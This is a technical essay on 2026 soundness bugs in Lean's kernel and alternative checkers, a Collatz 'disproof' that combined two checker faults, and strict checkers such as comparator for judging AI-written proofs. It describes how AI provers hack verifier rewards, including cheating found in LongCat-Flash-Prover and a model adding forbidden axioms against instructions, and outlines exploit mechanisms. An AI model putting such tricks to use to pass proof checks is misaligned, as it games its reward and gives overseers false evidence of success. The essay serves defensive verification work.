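In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, search several checkers for soundness bugs, with tips from experts. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

Stérin cautioned that the Rocq search had better tips, which may explain part of the gap between seven bugs in Rocq and none in Lean. Rocq's kernel also does more work than Lean's, including termination checking that Lean leaves to the elaborator, so there are more places for a bug. The comparison between Lean's own checkers is more useful for anyone who plans to rely on a second one. The search found bugs in both of the alternative checkers, which is unsurprising given that far fewer people use them.

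The result for the official kernel held up for about four months.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The kernel bug mentioned earlier, which needed hostile code in the kernel's process, was the first of the summer. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. The kernel checked ordinary definitions and theorems for free variables but did not check the values of opaque definitions, which later proofs cannot unfold. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, which examines an exported proof in a separate process.

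Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a more serious case, a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Nobody has proved or refuted it in nearly a century. Kumar's disproof contained no sorry and passed both the official kernel and a version of nanoda about a week old. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it that day.

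The kernel missed a check on nested inductive types, such as a type of trees in which each node holds a list of further trees. When such a definition contained an argument that it never really used, the kernel did not check that the argument had the right type. Leonardo de Moura describes this as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory, in a postmortem that skybrian excerpted on the discussion site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The elaborator does make the check, so an ordinary definition could not trigger the bug. A metaprogram had to send the faulty definition straight to the kernel.

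Once the kernel had accepted the definition, the definition became part of the exported file. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore warns that people could exploit this bug even against comparator. Moving the final check to a separate process protects against tampering, but the kernel in that process had the same bug.

The bug was already present in Lean 4.28.0. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs, keeps the false proof as a test case, and its page *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that the 4.28.0 kernel accepts it. Stérin therefore almost certainly searched a kernel with at least one bug of the kind the search was meant to find.

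People who read Kumar's proof soon noticed a problem, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* reports that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the cheating. Kumar doesn't seem to have intended a lasting deception. By the same account, he used the bug "cheekily" in launching his company, whose product relies on Candle, a checker he co-wrote that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

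### More kernel bugs in August

The developers then went through the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists 12 kernel changes, including the two fixes from July. It describes five of the 12 as fixing soundness problems and a sixth as possibly fixing one. Two of those five problems affected users of comparator. Most of the other changes added precautions that no known exploit required.

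Fixes for three more routes to a proof of False followed eleven days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. The underlying bugs were quite different from one another.

One bug involved the kernel's test for whether two terms are definitionally equal. The test never declares unequal terms equal, but it sometimes misses an equality that holds. It could therefore find that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to find that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results and combined them, so its result for a and c could depend on which comparisons it had already made. The combined results followed from correct ones, but other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same result each time, and an OpenAI agent used the inconsistency to build two different proofs of False. The developers now store only the result of each exact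 comparison.

Another bug involved the kernel's rule against extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. If a user could extract a number from a proof, one proof might contain 0 and another 1, and their equality would give 0 = 1. To enforce the rule, the kernel must check whether a type is a proposition. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the kernel could not determine this for some malformed terms and proceeded as if the type were not a proposition, when it should have rejected the terms.

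The remaining fault was in memory management rather than logic. Lean counts the references to each object in memory to know when to free it, and it had no protection against the counter overflowing. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a specially built proof could corrupt the kernel's memory and make the kernel accept False. The same release also required a newer version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could produce wrong results in rare cases. The trusted base therefore includes the runtime system and the arithmetic library as well as the kernel's own short program.

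*Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, September 2026) describes further defensive checks. For instance, the kernel now checks the rules it generates for reasoning about each inductive type, which it previously accepted without checking. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published the same month is not one of these cases, because it relied on a fault in compiled code.

### Whether independent checkers catch each other's bugs

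A natural defence is to require two checkers to accept each proof. The main alternative to the official kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another checker, lean4lean, is a port of the official kernel into Lean, so the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as not really independent. One would expect lean4lean to share the official kernel's bugs and nanoda to catch them.

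The four bugs that did not depend on hostile code in the kernel's process, and for which the release notes or postmortem report on other checkers, fit this expectation only in part:

| Fault in the official kernel | Fixed | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (issue 14576) | 28 July | Did not have the fault | Had the fault |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | 21 August | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
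| Failure to reject unclear types | 21 August | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have the fault |
| Overflowing memory counter | 21 August | Unaffected | Not reported |

The independently written checker accepted the false proof that used the fault with unclear types, while the port was apparently safe. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the programs' histories. Separate authorship reduces the number of shared mistakes, but two programmers can still overlook the same awkward case.

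The Lean Kernel Arena offers more evidence of shared mistakes. In late November 2026 it listed results for 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven checkers, including version 4.35.0 of the official kernel and a current version of nanoda, accepted none. The other nine made 29 wrong acceptances in total. Six of them accepted the same proof, a test whose name suggests that it concerns nested inductive types. If the 29 acceptances had been spread at random over the 97 proofs, the chance of six checkers accepting the same one would have been below one in 10,000. Common ancestry explains part of the overlap, since the six include two versions of metalean and two of nanoclo. Much of the rest is probably due to programmers' tendency to make mistakes where the rules are complicated.

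A perfect score in the Arena is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the invalid proofs are based on faults that somebody has already found, so a checker's developers can fix them before the next round, and the suite cannot include faults that nobody has reported.

### Why the failure rates don't multiply

Even when two checkers have no bug in common, the protection they provide depends on where the proofs come from. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each checker accepts one invalid proof in 10,000 and that their errors are independent. Both would then accept only about one in 100 million invalid proofs drawn at random. This estimate is reasonable for the mistakes of an honest user, who does not choose them with the checkers in mind.

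An estimate of how often two checkers both fail on random proofs is wrong for someone who sets out to defeat them. That person can study both programs, find a fault in each, and try to write one proof that exploits both faults. If this succeeds, both checkers accept that proof every time. The failure rate on the proofs this person submits is then 100%, although neither checker has become worse at judging random ones.

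The effort of finding the faults adds up rather than multiplying. If each fault takes 100 hours to find, an attacker needs 200 hours to find both, plus the time to combine them. By contrast, someone submitting random invalid proofs would need an average of 100 million attempts.

Kumar's proof was such a combination. The official kernel never inspected the unused argument in the faulty definition. nanoda did inspect it, but a separate bug made it skip verifying a type name in one kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it had been fixed a week before the official kernel's bug became public. Kumar's proof filled the unused argument with an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted before the fix.

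Only some pairs of faults can be combined like this. Issue 14576 meant that the official kernel would accept anything placed in a part of the proof it didn't inspect, so the attacker needed only a suitable mistake in the other checker. If a checker instead makes an error on a term it does inspect, a second checker that processes the term correctly will reject the proof, so the attacker needs a term that both get wrong. This may be why the two exploits based on stored equality results failed against nanoda. A second checker therefore gives more protection than the Collatz case alone would suggest, but how much more depends on which unknown faults remain.

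According to skybrian's excerpts from the postmortem, checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but users need current versions of both kernels. Following that advice would have stopped the Collatz "disproof", but not the proof based on unclear types, which needed only one mistake that both programs made.

The two bugs behind the Collatz proof came to light within days of each other. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner suggested that the timing was close because models had become strong enough to find both bugs. If he is right, people will tend to discover bugs in different checkers within the same few weeks, and an attacker will more often have a usable bug in each checker at the same time.

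### Deliberate search and reward training

People looking for bugs, mostly with the help of AI models, found the faults behind these exploits. No theorem prover is publicly known to have found a kernel soundness bug during reward training.

Max writes in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of the bugs it reported deliberately or whether some came up when models were hacking their rewards. The Lean Language Reference describes the work as "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search but doesn't establish how the models first found each bug.

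An ordinary prover would have trouble reaching most of these bugs. The Lean developers say that the three bugs OpenAI reported all need deliberately constructed input and do not arise from ordinary source code. Issue 14576 was triggered with a metaprogram, so a harness that forbids metaprograms blocks the only known way to trigger it, along with many of the simpler tricks that LongCat-Flash-Prover found. A model that is allowed to write metaprograms can reach the kernel more directly.

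Requiring two checkers works better against blind sampling than against a deliberate attacker. Suppose a model happens to produce an invalid proof that the official kernel accepts once in 10 million attempts. A training run of 100 million attempts would reward about ten such proofs, perhaps enough for the model to start repeating the method. If the harness also requires a second checker with an equally rare but unrelated fault, the expected number falls to one millionth. Multiplying the two rates is roughly right because nothing has yet steered the model towards proofs that both checkers wrongly accept. An invalid proof that only one checker accepts gets no reward, so training cannot reinforce the first fault and then build on it. A person, however, can find the two faults separately. If both checkers have the same fault, the expected number is back to ten.

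These estimates assume that the model's training data contained nothing about the bugs. That will become less realistic, because reports, fixes and working false proofs for the bugs of 2026 are now public and may end up in future training data. A model could then reproduce a published exploit without having to discover one. This matters most for developers who keep an old version of Lean because their model was trained on its library, since that version also has the old kernel. They can keep the library and check exported proofs with a current checker. For example, the false proof in the Arena's test for issue 14576 was exported from Lean 4.29.1, and current checkers read that file and reject it.

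If a false proof did get past the kernel, somebody might still notice. Max and Thomas bet $256 on how long that would take. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and they need 48 hours or more to discover that a bug or a misleading statement makes it flawed. He expects this because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and he thinks their hacks will become subtle enough to pass a cursory review. Thomas also expects models to cheat and more soundness bugs to appear, but he thinks such exploits are brittle. An investigator can load the exported terms into a fresh copy of Lean, print them, translate them back into source text and look for odd behavior. The Collatz definition failed several of these checks.

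Thomas's argument is convincing for a short proof. He is more worried about an exploit inside a very large one, because language models can now easily write 100 million lines of code. The bet also covers only proofs that attract experts, for instance because they claim a significant result. A training run produces millions of proofs of routine problems, and a false one would earn its reward long before anyone investigated it.

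## What stricter checkers close and what they leave open

Developers can use existing checks instead of writing their own. They can list a theorem's axioms, recheck stored proofs with lean4checker, compare a submission with a reference file using SafeVerify, or run comparator with an independent checker turned on. Each is stricter than the one before, but slower or harder to set up.

### Axiom listing, lean4checker and SafeVerify

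An axiom list exposes gaps and unauthorised assumptions, but it is only as reliable as the environment it comes from. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, recalled two bugs that made Lean's axiom-listing command print misleading results. In the same thread, Thomas Zhu explained one of them, from Lean 4.19.0. The command skipped any declaration that the elaborator had recorded but the kernel had not, so it could miss axioms that the declaration depended on. Mario Carneiro replied that the code was correct for any environment the kernel would construct.

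lean4checker helps to establish that condition. It reads the declarations that Lean stored on disk during a build and runs them through the kernel again. According to the Lean Language Reference, this exposes theorems that a metaprogram added without a check, as well as mistakes in how Lean handles the kernel's state when it processes proofs in parallel. But lean4checker has no information about which theorem the developers wanted. A valid proof of an altered theorem passes, and so does an empty file. It also has no rule about which axioms are acceptable, so people usually combine it with an axiom list.

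SafeVerify, written by GasStationManager, adds the missing comparison by checking a compiled submission against a compiled target file, in which `sorry` stands in for each proof. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, SafeVerify replays both files through the kernel, then checks that every declaration in the target appears in the submission with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must be unchanged unless the target left them open, and the submission may use only the three standard axioms.

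SafeVerify leaves compilation to the user, and its documentation suggests a sandbox (a process with restricted access to the machine) because hostile code could modify files. It also replays only the submitted file, not its imports. When Rute asked Carneiro to try to break it, Carneiro noticed that a solver could hide anything in a second file and have the submission import it. GasStationManager had built the tool for single-file submissions, where this can't happen, and a training harness can accept only such submissions. In a January 2026 discussion of the Lean Kernel Arena, Rute mentioned other exploits that James Hanson had recently found, which affected SafeVerify but not comparator.

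### How comparator works

Henrik Böving developed comparator at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, to judge AI-written proofs in the AIMO mathematics competitions. The organiser writes a trusted challenge file containing the statement, and a configuration file that names the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. The solver supplies a solution file, which comparator treats as hostile. Reservoir's *Comparator* lists these steps:

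1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox.
2. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the resulting definitions and proof terms.
3. Comparator repeats both steps for the solution.
4. It checks that every declaration used in the target statements, directly or indirectly, is the same in both exports.
5. It checks that the proofs use only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the solution in Lean's kernel and, if the user has switched it on, in nanoda.

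Exporting protects the checker. Compiled Lean files contain pointers that a program follows without checking, so an attacker could craft a file that takes over any program that loads it. lean4checker and SafeVerify load such files directly. With comparator, an attacker could take over only the exporter, which can do nothing but send text to the checker. Böving explained this design in a thread started by Rute (2025), *FRO's new verifier*, and said that the checking logic, excluding these safeguards, was 176 lines of code.

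If comparator accepts a solution, its documentation guarantees that each listed theorem has the same statement as in the challenge, uses only permitted axioms and has been accepted by the kernel. The guarantee depends on six assumptions:

- The user controls or trusts the challenge's imports and the project's build settings.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution, or another hostile file, in a way that could have altered the challenge.
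- The sandbox program and the exporter are installed.
- The sandbox works, and the solution cannot escape from it.
- Lean's kernel is correct or, with nanoda switched on, at least one of the two kernels is.
- The user doesn't run comparator from a privileged account.

The assumption about earlier compilation is easy to violate in training. If a harness compiles each submission for a quick check and then runs comparator on the same machine, the submission could already have changed the challenge file. The strict check needs a clean copy of the challenge on a machine where no submission has run outside a sandbox. The sandbox itself has a known vulnerability, and the documentation includes a workaround for it.

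### What each tool catches

The table shows what each tool catches by itself, assuming that the developers permit only the three standard axioms.

| Gap | Axiom list | lean4checker | SafeVerify | comparator with nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement does not mean what was intended | No | No | No | No |
| Submission replaces or reinterprets the statement | No | No | Yes, for single files | Yes |
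| Theorem missing from the environment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| sorry or added axioms | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compiled code | Yes | Only up to Lean 4.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile code during compilation | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the sandbox holds |
| Kernel bug | No | No | No | Unless one proof passes both kernels |

Up to Lean 4.28, lean4checker couldn't recheck a proof by native_decide because it had no access to the compiled code. It accepts the axioms that native_decide has added since 4.29 because it doesn't restrict which axioms a proof can use.

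No tool checks whether the statement means what its writer intended. Comparator can only reduce how much a person has to read. Rute suggested extracting a short challenge file from a finished development, so that a reader could inspect the statement and its definitions without reading thousands of lines of proof. Böving warned that generating the challenge automatically from an untrusted source could easily go wrong. In training, the developers already have a statement for each problem and can generate the challenge from it. But if a language model translated that statement, the challenge is trusted only in the sense that the prover didn't write it.

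Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The challenge leaves a definition open for the solver to fill in, and comparator can check the definition's type but not whether it is a sensible answer. The documentation's example is a challenge that asks whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true by requesting a proposition equivalent to it. A solver could supply the Riemann Hypothesis itself. The documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for all such problems. If the answer has a standard form, such as a single number, a harness can avoid this by putting the answer in the challenge. The model then only has to prove the answer, which is often easier than finding it.

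Comparator seems able to keep false proofs that exploit the `apply?` bug from counting, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the bug as an example of a problem that comparator does not address, because it "operated below the tactic layer". Their appendix explains that Lean 4.9.0 dropped the theorem before it reached the kernel. Comparator looks for the theorem in the exported solution, so it would have nothing to match against the challenge and could not accept the proof. Böving made this point in October 2025, when Rute asked about exploits that stop Lean from storing a theorem. In Lean 4.15.0, comparator's axiom check would reject the proof for using sorryAx. These conclusions come from comparator's design, not from a test on the DeepSeek proofs, but the homework grader that reported the theorem missing in Lean 4.9.0 also compares a submission with a reference. Comparator doesn't repair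 the bug in Lean, which may be what Ammanamanchi and colleagues meant.

### What strictness costs

Strict checkers reject some valid proofs. Comparator requires the elaborated statements to match term for term, but the same source text can produce different terms in different files. This happens because Lean reuses automatically generated helper declarations, whose names depend on what else the file contains, as Eric Wieser explained in a thread started by Patel (2025), *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*. A looser comparison reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zhu described the checks for Seed-Prover, another AI prover, in a thread by Rute (2025), *Does anyone use Comparator?*. The team required only that the two statements be definitionally equal, yet a few valid proofs still failed because a standard header had changed how Lean read the statement. The team inspected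 those proofs by hand, which isn't practical for every rejection in a training run.

Faults in the tools can also cause rejections. Gross (2025) reported that *comparator* failed with an error on a very small example that used one of the standard axioms. Böving suspected that the error came from the replay code borrowed from lean4checker.

Patel's figures give some idea of how often a strict check rejects proofs that compile. Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent, wrote 234 proofs that compiled without sorry, and 203 of them passed SafeVerify. For GPT-5.1-Codex the numbers were 92 and 90, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 they were 45 and 39. Most failures were due to native_decide, and Sonnet occasionally added axioms even though Patel had told it not to.

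Whether these failures count as false rejections depends on which axioms the developers permit. One proof used native_decide only to show that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2. Another used it to solve an entire Putnam problem by going through all pairs of subsets of the numbers from 1 to 10 and counting those that qualify. SafeVerify rejects both. Its documentation points to a tool that replaces such steps with explicit proofs, which would let at least harmless cases like the first pass.

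Speed is the usual objection to strict checking during training. Comparator took 20 seconds to check a proof of an Erdős problem on one core of a fast desktop processor, with the library already built. Böving guessed that training would need a check to take a second or less, and Jannis Limperg pointed out that expensive graphics processors sit idle until the check finishes. Böving mentioned one possible shortcut, which is to treat theorems from a trusted library as axioms so that the kernel doesn't recheck their proofs. But he said that comparator spent most of the time on the sandboxed builds and exports that make it secure.

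The total computation is less of a problem than the delay. Only proofs that pass the quick check need the strict one, and at 20 seconds each, a million of them would take about 5,600 core-hours, or less than six hours on 1,000 cores. Kim and Yun already allowed Lean up to 15 seconds per proof in their training, which is comparable. A second kernel adds relatively little time, because nanoda checks Lean's mathematical library almost twice as fast as the official kernel. However, the 20-second figure comes from a single proof, and a server that runs many checks at once also needs memory for many copies of the library.

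Version limits may be a bigger obstacle for some developers. Comparator and its exporter have to match the project's version of Lean, and in early January 2026 Hanson got comparator to work only after going back to an earlier release. Kim Morrison then added a matching release of both tools and arranged the same for future versions of Lean. SafeVerify has separate branches for the older versions that particular provers used, including Lean 4.9.0 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Axiom Math's commercial proof-checking service offers comparator as a slower and more thorough option, but only for Lean 4.21.0, according to its documentation page *comparator*.

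These difficulties slowed adoption. When Rute asked in late December 2025 whether anyone used comparator, Boris Alexeev said he checked his Erdős proofs by hand or with his own script, which he called "definitely easily exploitable". The Seed-Prover team hadn't used comparator or SafeVerify either. Lean's leaderboard for AI provers now checks submissions with comparator, but 20 seconds per check is acceptable there because only finished results are checked.

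### Fast checks in training, strict checks on samples

Rute's compromise was to use a fast check for the reward and run a strict one periodically and on final results. In *A better Lean checker*, he described several levels of checking, from Lean's ordinary messages to a full replay of the proof and everything it imports. If a stricter level rejects a proof that a faster one accepted, the developers have found either a bug or a way for a model to cheat. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, agreed that full replay was unsuitable for a training loop and expected laboratories' needs to vary too much for one standard tool.

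How well this works depends on the size of the samples. Let q be the share of accepted proofs that are false, which in the earlier notation is ε(π)/P(A = 1). A random sample of n accepted proofs contains at least one false one with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of including one, n has to be about 3/q when q is small. At 20 seconds per proof, this gives:

| False share of accepted proofs | Sample needed | Checking time |
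|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 1.7 core-hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17 core-hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 166 core-hours |

A laboratory that trains large models can check even the largest sample. But these sample sizes are sufficient only if the strict check catches every false proof. If it catches only half, the sample has to be twice as large. The strict check can't reveal a misformalized statement at any sample size, because it accepts proofs of that statement too.

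False rejections make the results harder to interpret. Suppose that 0.1% of accepted proofs are false and the strict tool also rejects 1% of valid ones. In a sample of 2,995 accepted proofs, the tool would reject about 33, and only about three of those would be real cheating. Unless someone reviews the rejections, the developers may dismiss all 33 as noise.

Periodic sampling works best against an exploit that is spreading. Suppose the developers check 300 accepted proofs every ten training steps, and the share of false ones doubles between audits, from 0.1% to 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. Each of the first few audits could easily miss the exploit, but the chance that all four miss it is about 1%. The developers would very probably find it while it accounted for less than 1% of accepted proofs. An exploit that stays at 0.01%, perhaps because it works on only a few theorems, could go undetected through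 many audits, although it would have less influence on the model.

Keeping the strict check out of the reward also avoids rewarding the model for finding that check's faults. But by the time an audit finds a false proof, the model has probably already learned from the group that proof belongs to. Developers then have to fix the fast check and go back to an earlier version of the model, as Meituan did with LongCat-Flash-Prover.

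Böving declined to add a fast mode to comparator because he wanted every pass to mean the same thing. Niels Voss asked that any faster tool at least have a different name, since a flaw in it would otherwise damage trust in the full version. Rute thought that the community could build a fast tool from comparator's parts, and that without one, developers would unknowingly train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's front end.

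### Canaries

Planted false statements can reveal a flaw without a second checker. They are called canaries in GasStationManager's May 2025 thread. A canary can be a statement that the developers know to be false, or a statement and its negation placed separately in the training set.

If the harness accepts a proof of a known falsehood, the fault could be in the harness, the axiom policy, the compiler or the kernel, and finding out which takes further work. With a pair of contradictory statements, the developers don't need to know which is true, so they can make canaries from ordinary training problems, including ones that nobody has solved.

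The negation has to cover the whole statement, including its hypotheses. If the developers negate only the conclusion, both versions of a problem with contradictory hypotheses, such as FormalMath's sequence problem, will have valid proofs. Finding such a pair of proofs is a useful test for vacuous statements, but it doesn't show that the checker is at fault.

If the model proves none of the canaries, that is much weaker evidence. Canaries can't detect a statement that is too weak, since a proof of it is valid. They may also miss an exploit that arises only in particular proofs, such as the `apply?` bug, or one that rarely works. If a method of cheating works in one attempt out of 1,000 and the model makes eight attempts at each of 100 canaries, there is a 45% chance that none succeeds. Rute objects that a model may not seriously attempt a blatant falsehood. Pairs partly meet this objection,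 because the false member of a pair can look as plausible as the true one.

GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model that a canary catches, the remaining models may be those that "evolved" to avoid the traps. GasStationManager wasn't sure this was realistic and asked reinforcement learning specialists to comment.

If half of all training runs learn to exploit a loophole, and canaries catch nine in ten of these, then one in 11 of the runs that pass still cheats. That is a large improvement on one in two, but the cheating models that remain all use methods the canaries can't detect. Developers who keep restarting until a run passes will end up with such a model one time in 11, and they can't find out whether they have by running the same canaries again.

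Discarding whole models exerts only weak selection pressure, because each run provides a single pass or fail. Penalising the model during training whenever the checker accepts its proof of a canary would be riskier, because the model could learn to recognise false statements and cheat only on the others. Rewarding those proofs would be no better, since it would teach the model to cheat. It seems best to leave canaries out of the update and treat any accepted proof of one as a reason to repair the checker. Developers can then resume training from a checkpoint from before the exploit, using new canaries.

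### Rute and GasStationManager on whether to expect flaws

The proposals for canaries came out of a disagreement about how good a checker could become. In May 2025, GasStationManager argued that proof checkers would always have occasional bugs, that models would find them given enough exploration, and that developers who only fixed each bug would be in a constant arms race. GasStationManager also argued that the existing set-up gave models an incentive to break the checker and that nobody would be notified when they did, so training should be designed to work with a flawed checker.

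Rute questioned whether there would always be bugs. He thought the attack surface could be made very small if developers relied only on a small amount of heavily inspected code. Independent checkers, occasional translation into other proof assistants and a formally verified kernel could reduce it further. He thought DeepSeek had trusted Lean's front end too much, and that the standard tools lacked two simple functions, checking axioms and comparing the theorem before and after. With good standards, he thought, such problems would become rare unless a model found "a true bug in the actual kernel" or did something equally extreme.

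GasStationManager and Rute partly agreed. GasStationManager accepted that the kernel and the standard axioms might be enough to rely on for now, but wanted protection for people who also have to trust the compiler. Rute called these worries fair and said people should keep looking for exploits.

Later developments support Rute. Comparator provides the functions he asked for, with a small core. Judging by its documentation, it should reject all nine classes of cheating that Meituan found in LongCat-Flash-Prover, since each alters the statement, adds an assumption, keeps the theorem from being properly checked or interferes with how Lean processes the file. So the exploits known from training are the kind he expected better tools to stop. No prover is publicly known to have found a kernel bug while training for reward.

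This record may understate the problem, however. Rute pointed out that a model that learned to switch off kernel checking would quickly become useless, and its developers wouldn't release it. Outsiders mainly see exploits that were subtle enough to survive until publication, or that a team chose to describe.

The kernel bugs of summer 2026 support GasStationManager's view. The exploit in issue 14576 worked even against comparator, and nanoda accepted a false proof based on another of the bugs. Rute had treated a true kernel bug as an exceptional case, but several appeared within 15 months. The LongCat-Flash-Prover incident also partly supports GasStationManager's view, because a small attack surface protects only the developers who adopt it. Meituan published it in March 2026, months after comparator had become available, and the harness still lacked the checks that Rute had considered easy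 to standardise.

Rute seems to have been right about which exploits good tools can stop, and GasStationManager about how developers should plan. In practice, their views differ mainly on what to do after adopting a strict checker. A developer who expects further flaws would keep the canaries running and store every accepted proof with its challenge file. When Lean's developers fixed issue 14576, anyone who had stored their proofs this way could have rechecked them with the new kernel and found out whether a model had ever been rewarded for using the bug.

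## What safety arguments for auxiliary rewards assume about the final check

An auxiliary reward gives a prover something to learn from when none of its attempts passes, but the model may also collect it without proving anything. Developers have several standard arguments that this is safe, all of which rely on the final reward to decide what counts as success. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption explicitly: rewards from a proof assistant are "cheap, scalable, and perfectly accurate", unlike learned reward models, which a policy can exploit.

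If some outputs have A = 1 and T = 0, the arguments still protect acceptance, but they no longer protect real success.

### Three systems and their final checks

Kim and Yun's prover earns a score for each tactic as well as a reward for the whole proof. They checked proofs through a REPL with Lean 4.9.0-rc1, a release candidate of the version in which Zhu traced the `apply?` bug, but they report no false proofs.

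In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to shorten valid proofs. The reward was the fraction by which the new proof was shorter, or zero if it was invalid. Lean checked validity during training. Gu and colleagues also ran SafeVerify on the four proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that they shortened at the end.

Vamshi and Yang's tree search uses an auxiliary reward but involves no training. A language model rates each proposed step from 0 to 1, and the search adds this rating to the share of proofs built on that step that compile. Because the two parts have equal weight, a step rated 0.9 with no proofs that compile outranks a step rated 0.3 with half its proofs compiling. This is fairly harmless in a search because a misleading rating only wastes attempts, and because Vamshi and Yang audited the axioms of every accepted proof afterwards.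 In training, a misleading rating would also change the model.

### How much real success a flawed check can cost

A short calculation limits the damage from an imperfect check. It is an original derivation, not a published theorem, and it starts from the relation between the two error rates. For any policy π,

E[A] = E[T] + ε(π) − δ(π).

Let π_A be the policy with the highest probability of acceptance and π_T the one with the highest probability of real success, among all the policies that training could produce. Since π_A does at least as well as π_T on acceptance,

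E[T under π_T] + ε(π_T) − δ(π_T) ≤ E[T under π_A] + ε(π_A) − δ(π_A).

Rearranging this, and dropping two terms that can only reduce the loss, gives

E[T under π_T] − E[T under π_A] ≤ ε(π_A) + δ(π_T).

So the policy with the highest acceptance rate falls short of the best achievable real success rate by at most its own false-acceptance rate plus the false-rejection rate of the truly best policy. Suppose the truly best policy proves 60% of the theorems, but the harness times out on some of these proofs, so its acceptance rate is only 55%. Another policy proves 10% of the theorems and gets false acceptances on a further 50%. Training favors this second policy because its acceptance rate is 60%, and the resulting loss of real success is 50 percentage points, which is within the bound of 55.

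The ε in the bound is a property of the optimized policy, and it can differ greatly between versions of one model, as it did for LongCat-Flash-Prover.

An auxiliary reward adds one more term. Let F lie between 0 and 1, and let π_R be the policy that maximizes A + λF. This policy can give up at most λ in acceptance for the sake of F, so

E[T under π_T] − E[T under π_R] ≤ λ + ε(π_R) + δ(π_T).

The usual safety arguments address the λ term by explaining why F can't divert training much from getting proofs accepted, or why the diversion eventually disappears. They don't reduce ε(π_R), and a badly chosen F can increase it.

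### Potential-based shaping

The strongest of these arguments is a theorem from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It applies to tasks in which a learner moves through a series of states and earns rewards along the way. For a prover that writes one tactic at a time, the state is the proof so far. A designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that this extra reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever the potential.

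The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1, when the extra rewards over an attempt with N steps add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

When the auxiliary rewards are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero whenever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the theorem and not on what the model wrote. For example, let the potential be the share of five subgoals that the model has closed. Each closed subgoal then adds 0.2 to the reward. If the model gives up after closing three, the last step subtracts 0.6. The model gets early feedback on its progress, but progress alone doesn't increase its total reward.

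Ng and colleagues also showed that the form is necessary. Without further assumptions about the task, any other addition to the reward may make a worse policy optimal. They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to additions of the wrong form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies.

In training a prover, shaping preserves the optimal policy under A, the reward for acceptance by the final check. If an exploit gets more theorems accepted than honest work does, it is the optimal policy before shaping and remains so afterwards.

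Shaping could even help the model learn the exploit sooner. Kim and Yun describe the ideal potential as the probability that the proof so far can still become a valid proof. Developers would have to estimate this, perhaps by sampling many completions and counting how many pass. The estimate would measure the chance of acceptance rather than validity. If one line of tampering raised that chance from 1% to 95%, the model would immediately earn 0.94 for writing it. The shaping rewards would still cancel by the end of the attempt, but the learning algorithm would already have received a reward that singled out that line.

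Kim and Yun claim no guarantee of optimality, and their scores don't meet the theorem's conditions. They point out that for any one attempt, some potential has differences equal to the tactic scores, but the theorem needs a single potential for all attempts. The same opening tactic scores 1 if the proof passes and −0.05 if a later tactic fails, so the score depends on more than the states before and after the tactic.

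Shaping also has no effect if a method like GRPO adds up each attempt's rewards before comparing the group. Shaping adds the same constant to the total for every attempt at the theorem, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

### Capping the auxiliary reward

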